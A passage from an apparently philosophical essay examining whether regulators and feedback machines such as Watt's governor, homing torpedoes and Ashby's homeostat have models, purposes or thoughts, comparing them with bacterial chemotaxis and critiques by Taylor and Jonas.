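Wherever the valve jams, one outcome occurs a third of the time and another two-thirds, so the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is about 0.92 bits. A regulator that opens the valve a quarter of the way for a light load, halfway for a medium one and fully for a heavy one always produces the outcome "steady", which reduces H(Z) to zero.

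The proof starts by showing that an optimal regulator never lets one event lead to two different outcomes. Suppose that under a medium load the regulator usually opens the valve halfway but sometimes only a quarter, so that the engine is sometimes slow. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes more uneven and so lower their entropy, which means the regulator was not optimal. If several responses to an event all lead to the same outcome, we can pick one and always use it. Doing this for every event gives the mapping h.

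The second step matters for the heavy load, where a regulator that tosses a coin between "half open" and "fully open" is just as successful as the others, but its response is not a function of the load. Conant and Ashby admit that such regulators exist and call them unnecessarily complex. Their theorem therefore does not show that every good regulator is a model, despite the paper's title.

### How little "model" means

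The mapping h is a list that pairs loads with valve settings. It need not contain anything about pistons, steam or why a heavy load slows an engine. It need not even pair each load with a different setting. In the table, a regulator that opens the valve halfway for both medium and heavy loads is optimal, although which of the two loads is present cannot be identified from the valve setting.

A more extreme case is possible because entropy measures only how much the outcomes vary, not whether anyone wants them. If opening the valve fully made the engine race under every load, a valve jammed fully open would always produce the same outcome and so would count as an optimal regulator. Its response would also be a constant function of the load, which is still a function, so the jammed valve would be a "model" of the engine.

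In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth makes the related complaint that the original paper's title and summary are about as misleading as any he has seen in mathematics. People who make models usually try to reconstruct something about the system, but the proof does not require this. The blog post *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial. That seems a fair description of the theorem, though perhaps not of the paper's historical influence.

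Watt's governor does not fit Conant and Ashby's theorem very well. They distinguish regulators that respond to an error from regulators that respond to its cause. In their example of the second kind, a cow stands in a stream of ice-cold air, sensors in its skin detect the cold, and its brain temperature rises without first falling. The governor has no equivalent of these sensors, and its arms cannot move until the engine's speed has changed. Conant and Ashby call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because some variation in the outcome always remains. They concentrate on regulators that respond to the cause, although they say the theorem covers both kinds.

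Control engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle. A controller can cancel a given class of disturbances perfectly and robustly only if it contains a dynamical copy of whatever generates them. Ruffini explains in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) that the classical form of the principle applies to linear systems. If the disturbance is a load that changes once and then stays constant, the copy is a component that accumulates the error and holds its value when the error is zero. The simple governor lacks such a component, so it settles at a slightly different speed under a new load. The principle therefore does not show that Watt's governor contains a model, and where the principle does apply, the model may be a single stored quantity.

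### The 2025 theorem for embodied agents

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, try to repair the 1970 result with a theorem that covers every good regulator, including simple robots that perform tasks apparently without an internal model. They work with deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. At each step, an agent in state x takes an action r(x), its environment changes and produces a sensor reading s, and the agent moves to a new state u(x, s).

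A crude governor with only two arm positions illustrates the definitions. When the arms are low, the valve is open and the speed rises by 1 at the next step. When they are high, the valve is shut and the speed falls by 1. The arms then go high if the new speed is 100 or more, and low otherwise.

| Arms now | Speed now | Speed next | Arms next |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 98 | 99 | low |
| low | 99 | 100 | high |
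| high | 100 | 99 | low |
| high | 101 | 100 | high |

An observer first chooses a good set G, which contains every combination of agent and environment that counts as success. Here G can contain all speeds from 98 to 101, whatever the arms are doing. The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset, called a regulating set, that the combined system never leaves once inside. The four combinations of arms and speed on the left of the table form such a set, because each leads to another of the four.

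Virgo and colleagues then turn the regulating set into beliefs. If we call the set Q, the map from an agent's state x to its belief is

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in Q }

so the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that Q pairs with x. When the arms are low, the governor believes that the speed is 98 or 99. When they are high, it believes that the speed is 100 or 101.

These beliefs must change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the speed was 98 or 99 and opened the valve would expect 99 or 100 next. On sensing 100, they would conclude the speed was exactly 100. The governor's arms then go high, and its belief becomes "100 or 101". This is vaguer than the person's conclusion but consistent with it. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget detail in this way, but not to rule out a possibility that its earlier belief and the sensor reading leave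 open.

Under the theorem, an agent is a good regulator, for a given good set and regulating set, if and only if the map ψ gives it beliefs that update consistently, at least one of its states has a possible belief, and everything it believes possible satisfies its goal. The goal comes from G in the same way that the beliefs come from Q. The proof is short because the two maps are, as Virgo and colleagues put it, the original sets "in disguise". It restates what the combined system does in terms of belief and reveals no further structure inside the machine.

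### Doorstops and observers

A doorstop satisfies the theorem. It has only one state, so the belief attributed to it is always that the door is in one of the positions from which things will continue to go well. This belief never has to change, because the door never leaves those positions. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence and call the model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change as the detective interviewed witnesses and ruled out suspects. Most machines and animals probably fall between the two, and Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a full account of what makes a model non-trivial.

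The crude governor does better than the doorstop because its belief changes with the speed. But what it believes depends partly on which set of states the observer chooses. The middle two rows of the table form a smaller regulating set, because 99 with low arms leads to 100 with high arms and back again. An observer who chooses this set should say that low arms mean a belief that the speed is exactly 99, although under the larger set the same machine was unsure of the speed.

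Virgo and colleagues write that the beliefs "belong to the observer as much as to the agent itself", and link their approach to Dennett's intentional stance. In their view, the choice of interpretation is not arbitrary, because only some interpretations are consistent with how the system behaves. They also point out that their definition of regulation treats the agent and its environment almost symmetrically. An observer could therefore treat the engine as the regulator and interpret a speed of 99 as the engine's belief that the arms are low. Few people would do so, presumably because engines are not built to track governors.

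Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, describe a simpler case in which the physical facts don't settle what a device computes. An electronic gate puts out 5 volts only if both of its inputs are at 5 volts. The gate computes "and" if 5 volts means "true", but "or" if 0 volts means "true".

The theorem therefore supports only a weakened form of T2. Any good regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs, but T2 requires a state that represents the variable, and a doorstop has no state that varies. Bechtel's argument about the valve is more useful to a defender of T2 because it identifies a particular part of the governor and explains what uses it.

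### From having a model to thinking

Even if regulators have models in one of these senses, T3 still requires a step from having a model to thinking. Conant and Ashby's first example of a model is a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral. The replica matches the cathedral in far more detail than a valve setting matches an engine, but it does not think about the cathedral.

Broader definitions of "model" make the step harder. Ruffini measures the complexity of a regulated output by the length of the shortest program that would generate it. He asks how much simpler a regulator makes the output than it would be with the regulator switched off, and calls the difference Δ. He also defines M, the information that the world and the regulator share, as the saving in length when one describes the two together instead of separately. Given the output, the probability of any particular pairing of world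 and regulator is at most

C × 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant. If M falls short of Δ by 10 bits, the bound shrinks by a factor of about a thousand. A regulator that greatly simplifies its world's output therefore probably shares information with that world, and this sharing is what Ruffini means by a model. But a key also shares information with the lock it fits, because a description of either one makes the other easier to describe.

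A defender of T3 can fairly reply that a governor acts on what it represents, whereas keys and replicas do not. This excludes most of the absurd cases. But the angle of the governor's arms is used only to move the valve. What the detective learns from a witness can change which suspect he follows, which question he asks next and whether he believes another witness. He can also think about a culprit who is nowhere near him. Bechtel mentions the view that long-range planning calls for higher-level representations because the things planned for are absent. The governor cannot consider a load that has not yet arrived, or even keep track of the engine's speed if its spindle stops turning.

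The case for ascribing a belief joined to a goal is about as strong for the governor as for the cistern, and neither can draw inferences. Under McCarthy's criteria, we could ascribe a belief about speed to the governor if that were useful, but the equation for the arms is already more useful.

Bishop and Nasuto draw a similar limit for consciousness, which they think depends on metabolism. They take the condition in the 1970 good regulator theorem to be necessary for regulation but not sufficient for consciousness, and illustrate the difference with a thermostat. The condition is not strictly necessary for regulation, since a regulator that tosses coins can be optimal without meeting it. But their claim that it is not sufficient for consciousness is well founded, and the same is true of thought. A jammed valve can meet the 1970 condition and a doorstop can meet the 2025 condition, so neither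 is enough to make a machine think.

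## The homing torpedo: can a machine have a purpose of its own?

A homing torpedo steers towards a ship, for instance by following the noise of its propellers. Like Watt's governor, it acts to reduce an error, here the angle between its course and the direction of the noise. If the ship turns, the torpedo turns after it. This looks more like pursuing a goal than anything a governor does, so the torpedo is a good test of G2, the premise that a machine's program or construction is its motive.

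Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, claimed that such a torpedo is purposeful in itself, not just useful for somebody else's purpose. Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Wiener a mathematician and Bigelow an engineer. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft was going. Gunners needed one, according to Malapi-Nelson (2015) in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, because a shell could take up to 20 seconds to reach the right height, and by then the aircraft might be two miles further on. Wiener hoped to estimate the aircraft's future position statistically from its earlier ones.

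### How the 1943 paper classifies behaviour

Rosenblueth and his co-authors study an object through its output (any change it produces in its surroundings) and its input (any outside event that changes it), and deliberately ignore its internal structure. They define behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, which covers almost everything, and then narrow the definition in four steps.

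| Kind of behaviour | What it requires | An example | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | the object supplies the energy for its output | a torpedo driven by its own motor | a bird soaring on the wind |
| Purposeful | we can interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | a person lifting a glass to drink | a roulette wheel |
| Controlled by feedback | signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is going on | a machine that steers by the light of its target | a snake striking at a frog |
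| Predictive | the object responds to where the goal will be | a cat chasing a mouse | an amoeba following a source |

They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For the torpedo, this means being in the same place as the ship at the same time.

The third step is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, yet they also recognise purposeful behaviour without it. They probably mean that the snake needs to see the frog before it strikes, but the strike is too fast for any further signal to correct it. They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that is corrected for error along the way.

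Predictive behaviour can be first-order, second-order or higher. The cat makes a first-order prediction because it predicts only the mouse's path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction, of both the target's path and the stone's, and shooting with a bow requires a higher order still. A torpedo that always heads straight for the noise predicts nothing, while one that steers for a point ahead of the ship makes a first-order prediction. Rosenblueth and his co-authors suggest that people may differ from other mammals partly because they can make predictions of much higher order.

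None of the four steps mentions belief. If the classification is right, a machine can have a purpose without anything we would call a thought, so the paper does not directly support T3 or T4.

### Why the torpedo qualifies and the clock does not

Rosenblueth and colleagues reject the view that all machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel precisely so that its behaviour has no goal. A clock's designer has a purpose, and the clock moves in an orderly way, but not towards any particular final condition. People can use a gun for a definite purpose, but they can also fire it at random, so hitting something isn't part of how the gun itself works. In contrast, they call the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because it has a target-seeking mechanism.

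A torpedo that is ten degrees off course turns by ten degrees, whereas a clock that is ten minutes slow stays slow because the correct time has no effect on its hands. By the same reasoning, a modern clock that resets itself by radio signal would count as purposeful, at least while it was resetting. "Intrinsic" therefore seems to mean that the machine's relation to its goal helps to control what it does, regardless of who launched it or why.

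This kind of purpose is compatible with determinism. According to the 1943 paper, people had discredited teleology mainly because they took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. But a torpedo's rudder responds to the torpedo's present error, not to a future explosion. So the torpedo would be no less purposeful in this sense if G1, the premise that a machine's construction fixes what it does, were true of it.

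The torpedo's goal may also differ from the one its users had in mind. Suppose the ship tows a noisemaker louder than its propellers. The torpedo turns towards the noisemaker and corrects its course whenever it strays. The navy that fired it wanted to sink the ship, but its steering pursues the loudest noise. This supports the view that the torpedo has a goal of its own, because nobody in the navy wanted it to hit a noisemaker. It gives less support to the view that a machine carries out its programmer's thought, because the programmer was thinking about ships.

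### An over-correcting machine and a shaking hand

Feedback can also make a machine miss its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light and turns too far each time the light moves. The overshoot produces an even stronger signal in the opposite direction, so the machine swings back too far as well. Its swings may keep growing until it misses the light altogether.

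A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the machine corrects its course at regular intervals, and each time turns through k times its present error e. The next error is then

e′ = (1 − k) e

If k is 0.5 and the light is 20 degrees to the right, the error falls to 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5. If k is 2.2, the machine turns 44 degrees to the right, which leaves the light 24 degrees to its left. The next turn leaves the light 28.8 degrees to the right, and the one after that leaves it about 35 degrees to the left. Any value of k above 2 makes the errors grow.

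The paper compares this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, trying to drink a glass of water. The patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but as the glass nears the mouth, the hand swings back and forth more and more widely until the water spills. Rosenblueth and his co-authors found the likeness so vivid that they suggested the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

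This was a worthwhile hypothesis about the brain, and researchers could test it without deciding whether machines have purposes. It shows that the same mechanism may go wrong in the same way in a person and a machine. But the patient also wants a drink, and the comparison gives no reason to think that the machine wants anything.

### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly every definition in the paper. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he notes that if behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, then a still object behaves when others move around it, as a harbour wall would whenever a boat went past. He is right, but this only slightly weakens the paper's account, because the wall supplies no energy and so fails the first test for purpose.

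Taylor's complaint about "correlation" is more serious. The 1943 paper never defines the word, so he takes it in its ordinary sense of standing in some mutual relationship. Suppose a torpedo misses the ship, runs out of fuel and sinks. It has reached a final condition in which it lies at a definite distance from the nearest lighthouse, and so is correlated with it, yet nobody would call that the torpedo's goal. Taylor thought it hard to identify the goal of any lifeless thing's behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

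Feedback goes some way towards solving this problem. Anyone could discover by experiment, without asking the navy, that the torpedo's course depends on noise from the ship and not on the position of the lighthouse. The experiment can even give an answer the navy would dislike, as the noisemaker shows. But Taylor also restates negative feedback without mentioning goals, as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. If that captures the same idea, a physicist could describe everything the torpedo does without referring to a goal. The same might be true of a person's arm, however, and it wouldn't follow that the person had no purpose in moving it.

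Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They listed Taylor's targets, including their definition of behaviour, their use of "correlation" and their statement that a system may reach a final condition, and remarked that he seemed to object to almost everything they had written. They also argued that his criticisms were weaker because he had offered no account of purpose himself. Taylor accepted that he had offered none but denied that this weakened his criticisms. He was right, because one can show that a definition is too broad without having a better one.

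Taylor then proposed that an agent acts purposefully when it desires something and believes that its behaviour will bring it about. He acknowledged that Ducasse, in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*, had suggested the analysis. Taylor used "belief" broadly. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say that he believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. Perry (1917), in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, had already given a related definition, that an action is purposeful when it occurs because it agrees with what the agent expects.

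Perry's and Taylor's definitions are stricter than the 1943 paper's. A torpedo that steers for a point ahead of the ship has something like an expectation about the ship, but these definitions require an expectation about the torpedo's own action, for example that turning left will bring it closer. A simple homing torpedo has a fixed connection from noise to rudder instead of that belief, just as the thermostat has a wire to the furnace instead of a belief that furnaces give heat.

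The disagreement is partly about where to look for purpose. The 1943 paper derives the concept from our awareness of voluntary action, and calls the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact. By contrast, it finds no purpose in a movement that an experimenter causes by stimulating the brain's motor regions. Yet the paper's method examines only input and output. If the experimenter could make an arm carry a glass smoothly to the mouth, an observer might see no difference from ordinary drinking. A defender of the paper could reply that the stimulated arm would not correct itself if somebody nudged it. But the experimenter might correct it from outside, and the observer would then have to ask where the correction came from, which is a question about structure.

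### Jonas on final conditions

In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), Jonas too began with the idea of a final condition, and argued that it would make every process that runs down count as purposeful. The 1943 paper denies that a clock has a goal, for example, but a clock's spring eventually unwinds and its hands stop in a definite position. If reaching a final condition were enough for purpose, stopping would be the clock's goal.

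A cup of tea is more troublesome, because its behaviour resembles control by error. It ends at the temperature of the room, and gives off its own heat on the way there, so it seems to be active in the paper's sense. It also cools at a rate that is roughly proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's:

dT/dt = −c (T − T_room)

where T is the temperature of the tea and c a positive constant. The further the tea is from its final condition, the faster it approaches it. Read loosely, the definition of feedback would therefore make the tea teleological.

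A stricter reading excludes the cooling tea. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that signals from the goal restrict outputs that would otherwise go beyond it. The tea has no sensor to disconnect, and no missing signal would make it cool past room temperature. A torpedo with a disconnected sensor keeps running and will probably go past the ship. So Jonas's objection succeeds against the paper's definition of purpose, but not against the narrower idea of purpose controlled by feedback.

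### What it would be for the machine to fail

Jonas's next argument also applies to feedback. When the over-correcting machine swings past the light, every swing is exactly what its construction and input produce. He argued that the machine is equally "satisfied" at every step, whether it hits or misses, so the only goal it can miss is its users' goal. The patient with the shaking hand misses his own goal, because he wanted the water.

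An engineer could answer that failure does show up inside the machine. The error signal shrinks towards zero when the machine works well and grows when it over-corrects. This difference exists even if nobody is watching, so it can't depend only on what the users want.

The answer is right about the signal, but a growing signal isn't necessarily bad for the machine. Suppose a technician crosses two wires so that the torpedo steers away from noise instead of towards it. Its steering now tends to increase the angle it used to reduce, until the torpedo is heading directly away from the ship. The navy would call this torpedo defective, but someone designing a device to avoid ships might call it a success. Nothing in the torpedo favours one description over the other. We can say which outcome its steering tends to produce, but calling that outcome a failure requires a further standard, and here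 only people supply one.

### Replacing the pilot

Suppose a human pilot steers a torpedo towards a ship. The purpose belongs to the pilot, not to the whole made up of pilot, motor and explosive. Engineers then replace him with a homing device. Jonas argued that this replacement cannot give the whole a purpose. The part that had the purpose is gone, and a device that merely does the pilot's steering gives us no reason to think the torpedo has one.

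If the argument relies on the principle that a whole has no purpose unless one of its parts does, it would also rule out human purposes. No single cell in the pilot's brain intends to sink a ship, so by that principle neither the brain nor the pilot does. The principle also fails for ordinary machines, since a toilet cistern regulates its water level although no single part of it does.

Jonas's best answer is to drop the principle and make a narrower point about evidence. The pilot and the device may steer identically, but the pilot also has motives, and he could steer just as well if he believed in the war or if he hated it and feared his commander. Since a person can steer the same way from quite different motives, steering is weak evidence that a machine has any motive. This argument doesn't imply that the brain lacks purposes, because our reasons for thinking that people have them go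 well beyond how accurately they steer, and include the awareness of our own voluntary actions on which the 1943 paper itself relies.

The narrower argument shows that the torpedo's success in steering does not establish that it has a purpose, but leaves open whether some other machine could have one. Rosenblueth and colleagues expected that engineers might one day build robots with a mammal's structure as well as its behaviour, and remarked that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, even if it comes from a laboratory. If engineers replaced the pilot with an artificial copy that shared all his relevant features, Jonas could not deny it a purpose just because it was a replacement. He would have to say which features are relevant and why a homing device lacks them.

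### Serving a purpose and having one

Jonas holds that a thing can serve a purpose without having one. A hammer serves a carpenter's purpose but has none of its own. On his view the same is true of the torpedo, even though it can do much more of the job by itself. The word "intrinsic" obscures this distinction, because it can mean either that the machine contains the means of reaching a goal or that the goal is the machine's own. The 1943 paper shows only that the machine contains the means.

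The distinction between serving a purpose and having one is sound, but it doesn't settle whether the torpedo has a purpose of its own, because one thing can do both. A sheepdog serves the shepherd's purpose, and people bred its ancestors to do so, but it also has its own purposes, such as getting its dinner. The pilot also serves the navy's purpose while having his own. So a defender of the torpedo can admit that it serves the navy and still ask whether it also has a goal of its own.

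The noisemaker is the best evidence that the torpedo has a goal of its own, since the torpedo pursues something the navy never wanted. If such a goal is an outcome that a machine's mechanism tends to bring about, whatever its users want, then the torpedo has one. This is a real property, which the clock lacks. But it falls short of a motive, because a motive has to favour an outcome, and the crossed wires suggest that the torpedo's mechanism produces outcomes without favouring any. Having such a goal is therefore not enough to establish G2.

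### Interest between sensing and moving

Jonas's last argument about the torpedo was that sensing and moving, even when feedback connects them, do not make an action purposive unless some will or interest comes between them. A hungry fox that sees a rabbit may chase it, while a fox that has just eaten may let it go. Both foxes see the same thing, but they move differently because their interests differ. In the torpedo, the noise moves the rudder with no interest in between.

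This is an early form of the claim that machines have no gap, but it differs from the argument in G1 to G4. That argument starts with a motive, and the action follows from it with nothing in between. Jonas starts with sensing and holds that no motive comes between it and the action. He could accept something like G3, because the torpedo does respond directly, but he has to reject G2. If he is right, it makes no sense to ask what separates the torpedo's motive from its action, since it has no motive.

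The difference matters because people often act without a gap after the motive. The 1943 paper says that when we decide to drink, we choose a purpose and not a set of muscle movements, and "the reaction follows automatically". A thirsty man who reaches for a glass without deliberating has a motive and acts on it directly. Jonas can agree, because the man's thirst still comes between seeing the glass and reaching for it. So the directness of a machine's response doesn't by itself distinguish it from a person, whereas the absence of a motive would. (Whether a program that compares its options has a gap of the kind Searle describes is a separate question.)

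However, not every internal state that comes between sensing and moving is an interest. Suppose a torpedo ignores all noise until it has travelled 300 metres, so that it cannot home in on the ship that fired it. The same noise now has different effects depending on a distance counter, much as the same rabbit has different effects on the two foxes. Few people would call the counter an interest. Jonas therefore needs to explain how hunger differs from a counter, and the difference can't just be that hunger changes how the animal responds.

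One possibility is that hunger feels like something to the fox. Sachs (2023), in *Naturalized Teleology*, reads Jonas as grounding the reality of purpose in phenomenology, the study of first-person experience, rather than in scientific explanation. That would explain the difference between the fox and the torpedo, but it makes the argument hard to test on anything that cannot describe its experience. Sachs looks instead to how living things are organised, which might account for purpose without Jonas's phenomenology. In a further argument that points in this direction, Jonas held that an animal has interests because it has needs and must keep acting to stay alive, whereas a torpedo needs nothing.

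## Ashby's homeostat and a swimming bacterium: does having something to maintain supply a motive?

Jonas ended his critique of cybernetics by arguing that only living things have needs, and that need is what makes an object into a goal. An organism must keep rebuilding itself through metabolism, the chemical turnover that supplies its energy and materials, and it dies if this stops. A rabbit can be a goal for a fox because the fox has to eat, whereas a torpedo gains nothing by reaching a ship and is destroyed when it does.

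Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, find two ideas in Jonas that broaden the argument: that metabolism marks out the beings that act with a purpose, and that evolution makes it implausible that humans are the only such beings. If both are right, a bacterium should have goals, and a machine without a metabolism should have none, even if it keeps some condition of its own within limits. Ashby's homeostat, an electrical machine of the late 1940s, is such a machine. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a good comparison because biologists know in detail how it finds food.

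### Four magnets and 390,625 settings

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat long before he helped prove the good regulator theorem. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) describes its four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. When a magnet turns away from its central position, its unit sends the other three a current roughly proportional to the deviation, so every magnet pushes on every other. Components on each connection set the direction and strength of the push.

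With some settings, the magnets return to the centre and resist displacement, but with others a small movement grows until they swing right out. A second feedback loop corrects this. When a magnet is about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and a stepping switch moves to a new setting. The switch keeps stepping while the magnet stays that far out. Each unit's switch has 25 positions, so the four switches together allow 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers, so the order of the settings does not depend on what has gone wrong.

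In one run, a single unit fed its current back into itself. An operator pushed the magnet aside and it came back. The operator then reversed the connection between output and input, so that any deviation grew. The magnet swung past the limit, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to work. After a second reversal, the switch passed through three settings that failed before a fourth brought the magnet back. Any setting with a negative sign works in this arrangement. If about half the settings are negative, three failures in a row should happen about one time in eight.

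Ashby also tried complications that nobody had thought of when building the machine. In one test, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached a combination that restored stability. Removing the fibre made the system unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

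This is a problem for the claim that a machine carries out a thought somebody programmed into it. Ashby supplied the limit and a means of searching, but he had no thought about glass fibres for the machine to carry out. The homeostat is still a determinate machine, as G1 requires, since the positions of its magnets and switches together determine what happens next. Ashby points out that someone who could see only the magnets would think their behaviour had changed spontaneously. So a machine's construction can determine everything it does, including actions nobody had in mind.

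### What the homeostat has at stake

A torpedo with crossed wires steers away from its target and has no way to correct this. Ashby compares the homeostat with an aircraft's automatic pilot that has a similar fault. If a mechanic connects the pilot to the ailerons in reverse, it increases every roll and never stops doing so. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but once the roll was large enough to start its switches, it would step to a setting that brought the aircraft level.

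Unlike the torpedo, the homeostat therefore contains a test that separates wirings that work from wirings that don't. But Ashby chose the test. If a technician rewired the relay to close when the magnets were near the centre, the machine would step past every setting that held them there and stop at one that drove them to the edge. It would search just as persistently, and nothing in it would suffer from the change.

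The homeostat maintains something, but failure has almost no effect on it, because the rest of the machine does not depend on where its magnets point. Its electricity comes from outside. If no setting works, the switches keep stepping until somebody turns the machine off, and it is the same machine the next day.

Ashby thought that living things adapt in the same way, and his main example shows that some responses sacrifice more than others. He quotes the zoologist Herbert Jennings on *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When Jennings directed a cloud of carmine grains at one, it first bent to one side, then reversed the beating of its cilia (the tiny hairs that draw in water), which threw the grains off. If they kept coming, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute, where it was safe but could not feed. Eventually it broke loose and swam away.

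The resemblance is imperfect, because *Stentor* usually reacts in a set order, from the mildest reaction to the most drastic, whereas the homeostat's settings are in random order. Ashby also says that an organism's behaviour must start to change before conditions reach the extremes it can survive, but the homeostat has no such extreme beyond its 45-degree limit.

### How *E. coli* finds food

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. The biophysicist Howard Berg explains in Atlas of Science's *How bacteria swim* that when all the flagella turn counter-clockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When one or more turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles into a more or less random direction.

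*Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* puts the average run at about 1 second and the average tumble at about 0.1 seconds when no chemical is attracting the cell. In *Cellular Motility*, Lecuit reproduces the track of one cell from an experiment that Berg and Brown published in 1972. The cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at an average speed of about 21 thousandths of a millimetre per second. Its longest run lasted 3.57 seconds. In steady surroundings, a run is equally likely to end at any moment, so about one run in 35 should last at least that long if the average is 1 second.

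Each tumble points the cell in a random direction, but a run tends to last longer when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so the cell drifts towards the source. To do this, the cell must detect the rise. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, showed that a related bacterium, *Salmonella*, responds to change over time. They moved bacteria suddenly from one uniform concentration to another. A drop made the cells tumble and a rise made them swim smoothly, although the concentration was the same at both ends of each cell.

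*Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) measured the comparison in *E. coli*. The cell responds to

(weighted concentration over the past second) − (weighted concentration over the 3 seconds before that)

Suppose, for simplicity, that each term is a plain average, and that the concentration has been rising by 1 unit a second and has now reached 100. The first average is 99.5 and the second is 97.5, so the difference is +2 and the run tends to continue. If the concentration had been falling at the same rate, the difference would be −2. In a uniform broth the difference is zero at any concentration.

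The mechanism is a short chain of proteins, which *Estimating cellular parameters through optimization procedures* sets out:

1. An attractant binds to a receptor on the cell's surface, which reduces the activity of an enzyme called CheA.
2. Less CheA activity means less of the active form of another protein, CheY.
3. Active CheY makes the motors more likely to switch to clockwise, so with less of it the cell tumbles less often.
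4. Two further enzymes, CheR and CheB, add and remove small chemical tags called methyl groups on the receptors. This gradually returns CheA to its earlier activity, even if the attractant is still there.

The last step, adaptation by methylation, is slow, so the methyl tags reflect the concentration a few seconds ago. The cell responds to the difference between that concentration and the present one. Mutants with defects in both methylation enzymes still responded to the concentration over the past second much as normal cells did, but they did not compare it with the earlier period. After a small step change in concentration, they did not adapt for up to 12 seconds.

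*E. coli* thus has an intermediate process between sensing and moving, but that process compares the present with the recent past, not one course of action with another. Berg describes the cell as asking whether the concentration is going up, and calls it an optimist. The description helps people remember the strategy, but the chain of proteins explains the same behaviour without assuming that the cell asks questions or feels optimism.

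### Swimming towards a useless sugar

If need makes food a goal for *E. coli*, we might expect the cell's need for food to influence where it swims. The biochemist Julius Adler tested something close to this in 1969. He used two mutant strains that lacked the three enzymes needed to break down the sugar galactose. Both still swam strongly towards galactose. He also found that normal cells were attracted to the amino acid serine but not to pyruvate, which they make from serine and readily use. He concluded that the cells detect the attractants themselves, not any benefit from consuming them.

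The mutants resemble the torpedo that chases a noisemaker. In both, the steering responds to a signal that usually accompanies something else, and it still responds when the signal occurs alone. So the bacterium's need for food, which the torpedo lacks, plays no part in the moment-to-moment steering that Adler studied. The need does help explain why bacteria have such receptors, since ancestors that swam towards sugar presumably left more descendants.

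Later research complicates Adler's conclusion. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, review evidence that metabolism steers some bacteria. In *Azospirillum brasilense*, a soil bacterium, blocking the metabolism of an attractant stops the cell's attraction to that chemical but not to others. Chemicals that resemble an attractant but the cell cannot use do not attract it. If another usable food is already present, the cell stops responding to all the attractants studied. Even in *E. coli*, researchers have seen cells swim towards glycerol at concentrations similar to those at which Adler found no attraction. *Bacterial Chemotaxis* suggests that both kinds of mechanism may operate in that species.

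*A. brasilense* seems to have something like the interest that Jonas required between sensing and moving, because whether a chemical attracts it depends on what else it has to live on. A torpedo's response to noise can also change with its distance counter, but the torpedo doesn't need the counter to reach any particular number. In the bacterium, the condition that alters the response is part of the process that keeps the cell alive.

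Egbert and colleagues show that this could take very little machinery. Their simulated cell has no sensors. It takes in materials and energy to make a catalyst, which helps make more of itself but also breaks down. The more catalyst there is, the more likely the cell is to tumble. A well-supplied cell therefore tumbles more or less in place, while a poorly supplied one keeps swimming forward and may reach somewhere with more supplies. The model is a proof of concept, not evidence about any real species, but it shows that the state a cell has to maintain can also control its movement.

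### Whether the bacterium thinks

The Chilean biologists Maturana and Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis" for the way a living system continually produces its own parts. They held that living is itself a process of cognition, so for them *E. coli* has cognition simply because it is alive, whether or not it swims. The philosopher Pamela Lyon also credits bacteria with cognition, but her case rests more on particular abilities, such as sensing, memory and distinguishing good conditions from bad. In *The Human Stain*, Lyon and Keijzer describe an obstacle to such views, the strong thesis that cognition is a particular type of information processing which, in nature, takes place in a brain, above all a human one.

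Maturana and Varela's definition counts against the claim that self-regulating machines think, even though it sets a low bar for cognition. If cognition comes from a system producing itself, the thermostat, the governor and the homeostat all lack it, because people made their parts.

van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken (2006), in *Principles of minimal cognition*, ask for more than being alive. They tie minimal cognition to sensorimotor coordination, in which what an organism senses guides its movement, and its movement changes what it senses next. Chemotaxis (movement guided by chemicals) fits this well, whereas a cell that merely adjusts its internal chemistry does not. But a homing torpedo also fits, unless we add that the coordination must belong to a living thing. With that addition, we still need to know why life makes the difference, which was the question Jonas tried to answer.

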